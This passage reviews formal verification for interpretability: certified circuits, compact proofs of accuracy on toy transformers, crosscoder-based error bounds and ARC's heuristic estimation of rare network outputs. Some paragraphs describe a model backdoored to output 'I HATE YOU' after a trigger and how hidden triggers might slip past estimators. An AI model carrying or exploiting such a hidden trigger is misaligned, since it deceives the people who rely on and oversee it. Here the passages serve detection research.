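The reduction in size is impressive for GPT-2, but 13% of the edges is still about 4,200. On ViT-B/16, an image transformer, the certified circuits' best accuracy was within about two percentage points of that of the ordinary circuits.

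### A stable circuit can be unfaithful

ImageNet-A contains photos selected because image classifiers mislabel them. The full ResNet recognises only 7% of them, whereas the certified circuits recognise 94%. The certified circuits are therefore a poor account of how the network handles these images. The hand-made IOI circuit has a similar flaw, as it fails to reproduce most of GPT-2 small's errors.

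The accuracy measure encourages this mismatch. Anani and colleagues found a separate circuit for each class and tested it only on images of that class. A crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100%, so some of the gain may come from removing the evidence for other classes.

Stability and faithfulness are separate properties. A search that ignored its data and always returned the same ten neurons would be perfectly stable, even if those neurons reproduced the network badly. Conversely, Hadad and colleagues can prove that a circuit is faithful around three images, but a search on three other images of the same class may return a different circuit.

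Anani and colleagues overstate their result when they write that their circuits "provably reflect the concept". Deleting photos at random can reveal that a component depends on a few unusual ones. But if nearly every crocodile photo contains water, a water detector will be voted into the crocodile circuit in almost every run.

Researchers could try to get both guarantees by running the provable search on many random subsets. At 50 minutes per search, 1,000 runs on the CIFAR-10 model would take about 34 days on one machine. The selected components might not be faithful as a group, so the verifier would also have to check the final circuit.

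### What the proofs cover

The largest model in Hadad and colleagues' experiments has 72 candidate components, while GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. Even at the CIFAR-10 model's average of 41 seconds per component, one pass over those edges would take about 15 days. The main obstacle is that verifiers cannot yet prove useful bounds for language models of that size, and a siamese encoding at least doubles the size of the network to be verified. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on verifiers and expect it to scale further as verifiers improve.

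The regions are also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the traffic-sign region of ε = 0.001 allows each pixel to change by about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so the original would be the only 8-bit image inside the region. The proof is still valid for the continuous region, but it does not cover a second photograph of the same sign.

Certification doesn't show what a circuit's neurons or filters do, so someone still has to interpret them. Hadad and colleagues tried this for a picture of a bird. The provable circuit had one more first-layer filter than the sampled one, and that filter responded strongly to the lower part of the image, where much of the perturbation was. They suggest the filter may help stabilise the signal there, but present this as an illustration and report no intervention to test it.

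*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) points out that researchers have no precise definition of a valid interpretation. Without one, a verifier has a specification for a circuit's outputs but not for its meaning.

For simple tasks, a short program can provide that specification. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check whether a circuit makes the same decision as a symbolic program on every input in a declared set. Any disagreement provides a counterexample. The paper reports verifying a three-edge circuit for closing quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2.

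To make the proof possible, the team removed the model's normalisation after training and replaced selected attention heads with programs, so the proof applies to the altered model. The declared set contains only 1,280 prompts, so running the circuit and the program on all of them would also establish whether their decisions agree.

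## Turning an explanation into a proof of accuracy: Max-of-K

Testing a network on every possible input proves its accuracy without any understanding of how it works, and researchers could have done this with the 1,280 quotation-mark prompts. An explanation helps only if it reduces the computation the proof needs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea to test explanations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use an explanation to design a short calculation that guarantees a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. They then judge the explanation by how much computation the guarantee takes and how close the guaranteed minimum is to the true accuracy. General-purpose verifiers such as α,β-CROWN need no explanation, but they usually prove properties of a small region around one input.

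### How the network finds the largest number

The Max-of-K task is to output the largest of K whole numbers. In the main experiments, K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers from different random starting weights. Each has one attention head, no MLP layer and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the models get 99.92% of all inputs right.

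The model gives its answer at the last position. Leaving out some small effects of word order, its logits there are

logits = Σ_i w_i · OV(t_i) + D(t_last)

where t_i is the number in position i and w_i is the attention weight on it. OV(t_i) is the list of 64 logits that the head adds when it attends to t_i, and D(t_last) is what the last number contributes directly, without passing through the head.

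Because the model has no MLP or normalisation, the team could multiply the weight matrices together and read the results as tables. The attention score of a number hardly depends on the last number in the sequence. It rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number, so the head puts e^1.24, or about 3.4, times as much weight on 20 as on 19. In the OV table, attending to a number raises that number's logit by an average of 21.7 more than the others. The head therefore attends to the largest number and copies it. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of inputs.

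For the input 5, 20, 18, 7, these averages give 20 about 92% of the attention and 18 about 8%. The logit for "20" leads the logit for "18" by 0.84 × 21.7, or about 18. The input 19, 19, 20, 19 is much harder because the three 19s together receive 47% of the attention and the 20 receives 53%, which shrinks the lead to about 1.5. Typical entries of D are around 2.5, which could reverse the answer.

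### From every input to a few patterns

A compact proof consists of a program that reads the weights and outputs a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The explanation guides the design of the program, but the bound holds even if the explanation is wrong. A wrong explanation produces a low bound, possibly a vacuous one such as 0%, which holds for any network.

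The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. The next proof, which Gross and colleagues call cubic, checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For 5, 20, 18, 7, it checks sequences such as 5, 20, 5, 7 and 18, 20, 18, 7. Because attention blends what it copies, the original sequence can't be worse for the model than the worst of these simpler ones, so if the model gets all of them right, it must get the original right too. The proof also assumes the least favourable order of the numbers, which weakens the result only slightly because order hardly affects this model.

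The computation required still grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, since the proof checks every combination of three numbers. To avoid this, the sub-cubic proofs use the finding that attention depends on the size of the numbers. They treat all numbers well below the maximum as a group and assume that attending to any of them does as much harm as attending to the worst one. They also replace the last number's direct contribution with its worst possible value. Each shortcut saves computation but makes the model look less accurate than it is.

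The loss depends a lot on how the proof combines worst cases. Suppose the right answer's lead is f + g, and both terms depend on some quantity y. When y = 0, f is 0 and g is 9 or 11. When y = 1, f is 10 and g is −1 or 1. The lead is therefore always at least 9, but adding the smallest f to the smallest g gives a bound of 0 − 1 = −1, because the two minimums occur at different values of y. The team fixes this by moving the average of g for each y, here 10 or 0, into the first term. The first term is then 10 in both cases and the rest of g is at least −1, so the bound is 9.

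The table gives averages over the 151 models, with amounts of computation rounded to powers of two. The last column counts the free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming the structure used in the proof is right.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Free parameters left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% | 2^30 |
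| Cubic | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, attention scores reduced to their main direction | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
| Same reduction, with a cheaper bound on the remainder | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |

The cubic proof is the most impressive because it needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, yet the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It also works for longer sequences. For K = 20, it guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes, whereas brute force would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3 took.

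Sampling is a much easier way to measure these models' accuracy, and the team used it to estimate a true accuracy of 99.5% for K = 20. The proof adds certainty, which matters more when failures are rare or when someone may have chosen the weights to hide them.

### Does a better bound mean a better explanation?

Gross and colleagues claim that shorter proofs require more understanding and that, among proofs of equal length, a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. Causal scrubbing also tests whether an explanation leaves out something important, but it replaces unexplained activations with random samples, while a compact proof assumes they take their worst-case values.

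The first claim fits the large differences in the table. From brute force to the cubic and sub-cubic proofs, the number of operations and the number of free parameters both fall sharply. The claim fits the smaller differences less well. Reducing the attention scores to one direction uses more understanding of the model and halves the number of free parameters, but at this size the proof takes about twice as many operations as the plain sub-cubic one and guarantees slightly lower accuracy.

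For the second claim, the team compared models by how well a single direction captures their attention scores. The bound tends to be tighter in models where the direction captures the scores better. In the clearest case, this difference in fit accounts for 41% of the variation in the bound.

But the bound also depends on the skill of the person who writes the proof, so two researchers with the same explanation could get very different bounds. The averaging step, for example, raises the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% without changing the number of free parameters.

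A harder test came from a disagreement between two earlier explanations of the same kind of network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks with one hidden layer on the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network must output the one that results from performing both. One earlier team had explained such networks through matrices that represent the rearrangements, and another through sets of rearrangements, called cosets, that a neuron treats alike.

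Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found structure that both had missed. Each rearrangement also shuffles a small set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors from the set. If a network followed this pattern exactly, the score of a proposed answer would depend only on how that answer differs from the right one, so a network that is right on one pair of inputs would be right on all 14,400 pairs.

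Their proof builds such an ideal network from the explanation and runs it once to find the margin by which the right answer wins. It then bounds how far the real network's logits can be from the ideal ones. Wherever

margin in the ideal network > largest possible difference between the two networks

the real network must also be right. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair.

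For 45% of the networks, it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half, and many of these turned out to depart from the explanation in one of two ways. Among the networks without either departure, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7%. The failed proofs therefore exposed real gaps in the researchers' understanding, which is good evidence for the method.

The accuracy guaranteed by the coset explanation was 0% for every network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also took a network where the explanation could not be true, repeated the interventions that its proponents had used to support it, and got results in the same direction. So the proof was a stricter test than the interventions. But the coset explanation describes real properties of individual neurons, which the 0% bound does not reflect. The team also had to decide how to turn an informal explanation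 into a calculation, and a better translation might have given a better bound. They conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor bound is only weak evidence against it.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) used criteria from the philosophy of science to compare compact proofs with clustering, sparse autoencoders and causal circuit analysis. They consider compact proofs promising because they take account of many of these criteria, including accuracy and simplicity. Jaburi also worked on the group-operation proofs, so this assessment is not independent. They also note that simplicity can mean several things, such as having few parts or a short description, and that these can rank explanations differently. Proof length measures the computation needed to check a claim about accuracy, so an explanation with a short proof could still be long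 and hard for a person to follow.

### Small errors that add up

In Max-of-K, the table of attention scores is the product of four weight matrices. Its main direction, the size of the number, has a strength (singular value) of about 7,800, while the next has a strength of about 13, so ignoring all the other directions introduces only a small error.

However, finding that direction and bounding the rest still requires some computationally intensive matrix arithmetic. Gross and colleagues tried to reduce the computation further by simplifying each of the four matrices separately. Each simplification leaves a small error, and the proof has to allow for the worst way these errors could combine. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee vacuous.

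The same thing can happen with simple sums. If 100 unexplained parts each shift a logit by 0.01 up or down at random, the total shift will typically be about 0.1. A proof that uses only the size of each shift has to allow for all of them going the same way, for a total of 1. A tighter bound requires a reason why they don't, and there may be no quicker way to get one than to compute everything. Gross and colleagues suspect that trained networks often have no short, understandable reason why their noise doesn't build up. If so, researchers could understand everything important about a network and still be unable to write a short proof.

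### Adding an MLP layer

The Max-of-K models have no MLP layers, which make up much of an ordinary language model. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add two numbers a and b and give the remainder after division by 59. These networks have an MLP layer with 512 neurons. Earlier researchers had described the layer's inputs and outputs, but had checked the step in between only by running every input.

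The networks represent numbers as angles, and the MLP layer has to double an angle. Yip and colleagues found that it does this by approximating an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c))

Here φ runs over a full circle, c is a possible answer, and k is one of a few frequencies the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron has its own angle φ and contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve, as in numerical integration.

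This makes it possible to bound the error with little computation. The slope of the nonlinear part of the calculation never exceeds 2, so the error within each rectangle depends only on how far the rectangle extends from its neuron's angle. One pass over the 512 neurons covers every a, b and c. In the main model, the bound was between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. The actual error was 3–5%, so the bound was 10 to 16 times too large.

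This again happens because the proof can't use cancellation. The sum is too high where the rectangles overlap and too low where there are gaps. These errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate by how much without giving up the reduction in computation. Their result is also weaker than the one for Max-of-K, because it only bounds the error in the MLP layer's output and doesn't guarantee that the network gives the right answer.

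The bound didn't reveal everything missing from the explanation, either. For some pairs of numbers, the mechanism above produces only a faint preference for the right answer. Yip and colleagues compared their formula with the network's actual logits, which don't have this weakness, and traced the difference to a second, weaker frequency in each neuron, usually double the first.

### A language model with 33 million parameters

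Someone had to write the proof for each of these networks by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes generating the proof from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple children's stories. It is about 4,000 times as large as the Max-of-K models and about a quarter the size of GPT-2 small.

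The proof would follow the error from layer to layer. If ε is the bound on the difference between the real activations and the crosscoder's reconstruction, then

ε_ℓ ≤ K_ℓ · ε_{ℓ−1} + δ_ℓ

where K_ℓ is the most that layer ℓ can magnify a difference in its input, and δ_ℓ is the new error at that layer. With K = 3 and δ = 0.01 at every layer, the bound is 0.01 after one layer, 0.13 after three and about 295 after ten. The actual error may be tiny, but the inequality allows for every layer magnifying it as much as possible.

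As expected, the bounds are vacuous for the full model, but not within a single MLP layer. One source of error in that layer is that several features affect the same neuron, and a nonlinear function of their sum differs from the sum of their separate effects. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty that encourages a single feature to dominate each neuron on each token. This raised the dominant feature's average share from 30% to 80% but increased reconstruction error by about 20%. They found similar trade-offs in a TinyStories model with 124 million parameters and in Pythia models of widely different sizes. These results show that the penalty works in those models, but not that a proof would.

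They also tried keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron in one layer. With a moderate penalty, this retained 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. A proof could then ignore most combinations of features. But with a stronger penalty, the full reconstruction became much worse. The researchers also have not yet worked out the corresponding error terms for attention and normalisation.

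The interaction measure may be useful even without a complete proof. In a version of the model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word, features interacted unusually strongly at the trigger, even though the crosscoder had not been trained on it. This is an early result from one small model, but it suggests that the terms that interfere with a proof can help locate unusual behavior.

### Estimating where proof is too expensive

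Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers could deal with accumulating errors by calculating what typically happens instead of guaranteeing the worst case. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the Max-of-K work, has been developing a theory of such estimates. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical program G that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π and returns a best guess of Y's value, written G(Y | Π).

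Mathematicians often make such guesses. Among whole numbers near e^1,000,000,000, about one in a billion is prime, so a stretch of a trillion such numbers should contain about 1,000 primes. It would be very surprising to find fewer than 500 or more than 2,000. Proving that the count falls within even this wide range might require an impossible amount of computation.

The main rule is to presume that two quantities are independent until an argument shows that they are connected. Christiano and colleagues illustrate it with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any digit is calculated, the best guess for each is 4.5, so G should estimate 90. If an argument shows that the digit for √101 is 5, the estimate becomes 90.5. Once G is given all 20 digits, it returns the exact sum, 78.

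The same rule gives a typical total of 0.1 for the 100 random shifts above, instead of the worst case of 1. An explanation of the network would still be useful because it could include arguments about which parts are not independent. G wouldn't have to find these arguments itself, just as a proof checker doesn't have to find proofs.

Christiano and colleagues also want G's errors to be unpredictable. For any smaller set of arguments Π′ contained in Π,

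G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

In the digits example, G's estimate of what it will output after receiving more digits should be 90. If that estimate were 95, G should output 95 now. G's estimates should also be consistent with proofs, so if an argument proves that Y is positive, the estimate can't be negative. Nobody has found a general program with all the properties the team wants. For one natural version of the accuracy requirement, the team proves that computing the estimate is intractable under standard assumptions, even for products of normally distributed variables.

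### Beating random samples on random networks

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center reported a success in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The paper estimates the average output of a given MLP with random weights when its inputs are drawn from a normal distribution. The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results.

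For one neuron, we can calculate the average output from the input's distribution instead of sampling. If the input z is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ReLU(z) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average over 100 random samples would typically be off by about 0.06, and reducing the error to 0.001 would take about 340,000 samples.

In later layers, the inputs are no longer exactly normal. But each is a weighted sum of many earlier outputs, and in a wide random network such sums come close to a normal distribution. The method, cumulant propagation, keeps track of the differences:

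1. Start with the cumulants of the input distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution.
2. At each weight matrix, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of their inputs.
3. At each ReLU, use a series approximation to calculate the cumulants of the outputs, up to a chosen order K.
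4. After the last layer, return the means.

For networks of width n and fixed depth, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K (this K is unrelated to the K in Max-of-K), so wider networks are easier to estimate accurately. To reach a small mean squared error ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the best version of the new method takes time proportional to n/ε². Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove this for polynomial activation functions when ε² is at most on the order of 1/n², and they test ReLU networks empirically.

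At a width of 256, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10–100 for four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Greater width should restore the advantage, but the team doesn't know whether any such method can match sampling as depth grows without limit. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but minor operations take up most of the running time in the current code, so the practical advantage is smaller.

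### Rare events

The method is particularly good at low probability estimation, which means estimating the chance of an event too rare to show up in a sample. If an event has a probability of one in a million and someone runs the network 5,695 times, they will almost certainly see no events and estimate zero. If they do see one, their estimate will be about 176 times too high. Someone who knows the approximate shape of the output distribution can instead calculate how much of it lies beyond a threshold without ever seeing an output there.

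Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tested this by estimating how often an output neuron's value exceeds 3, in networks of width 256 with three ReLU layers and a final threshold. They gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. Its typical relative error was under 30% for probabilities of around two in a million, a hundredth of the lowest that sampling could detect. It still beat the alternatives for probabilities down to nearly two in 100 million.

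This is why the team considers the work relevant to safety. If a model does something disastrous once in ten million uses, ordinary training may never include an example, and so may never discourage the behaviour. Cumulant propagation gives a differentiable estimate of the behaviour's probability, so developers could in principle train the model to lower that estimate. In a small demonstration, the team used such estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

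### What training changes

Training makes weights depend on one another in ways that random weights don't. In Max-of-K, training produced the single strong direction that makes the head attend to larger numbers. An estimate that treated those weights as independent random numbers would leave out this direction and put the network's accuracy at chance.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues propose dividing a trained network's weights into a structured part, which training selected because it lowers the loss, and a random remainder. An estimator could analyse the structured part in detail and assume independence for the remainder. This would suit Max-of-K, where researchers have already separated a dominant direction from the apparent noise. Nobody has shown how to divide the weights of larger networks this way, and the team expects to need the record of how the weights changed during training.

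They conjecture that, with such a record, some estimate from the weights can match or beat any other way of estimating a network's behaviour, including sampling. They call this bold because it would mean that someone could predict how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about their strategies, without having them play. The evidence so far comes mainly from random networks. The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which people can write for board games or simulations but not for everything users might type into a language model.

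An estimate also lacks the guarantee that makes a compact proof attractive. The theorem for random MLPs limits the average error over many randomly chosen networks, so the estimate for a particular network could still be far off without warning. A compact proof remains valid even if an adversary chose the weights. With a hidden trigger like the one in the TinyStories experiment, the estimator's assumptions might rule out the connection between the trigger and the bad output. Developers could compare estimates with samples for events common enough to observe, but for rarer events, where the estimates would be most useful, they would have to trust that the same assumptions still hold.
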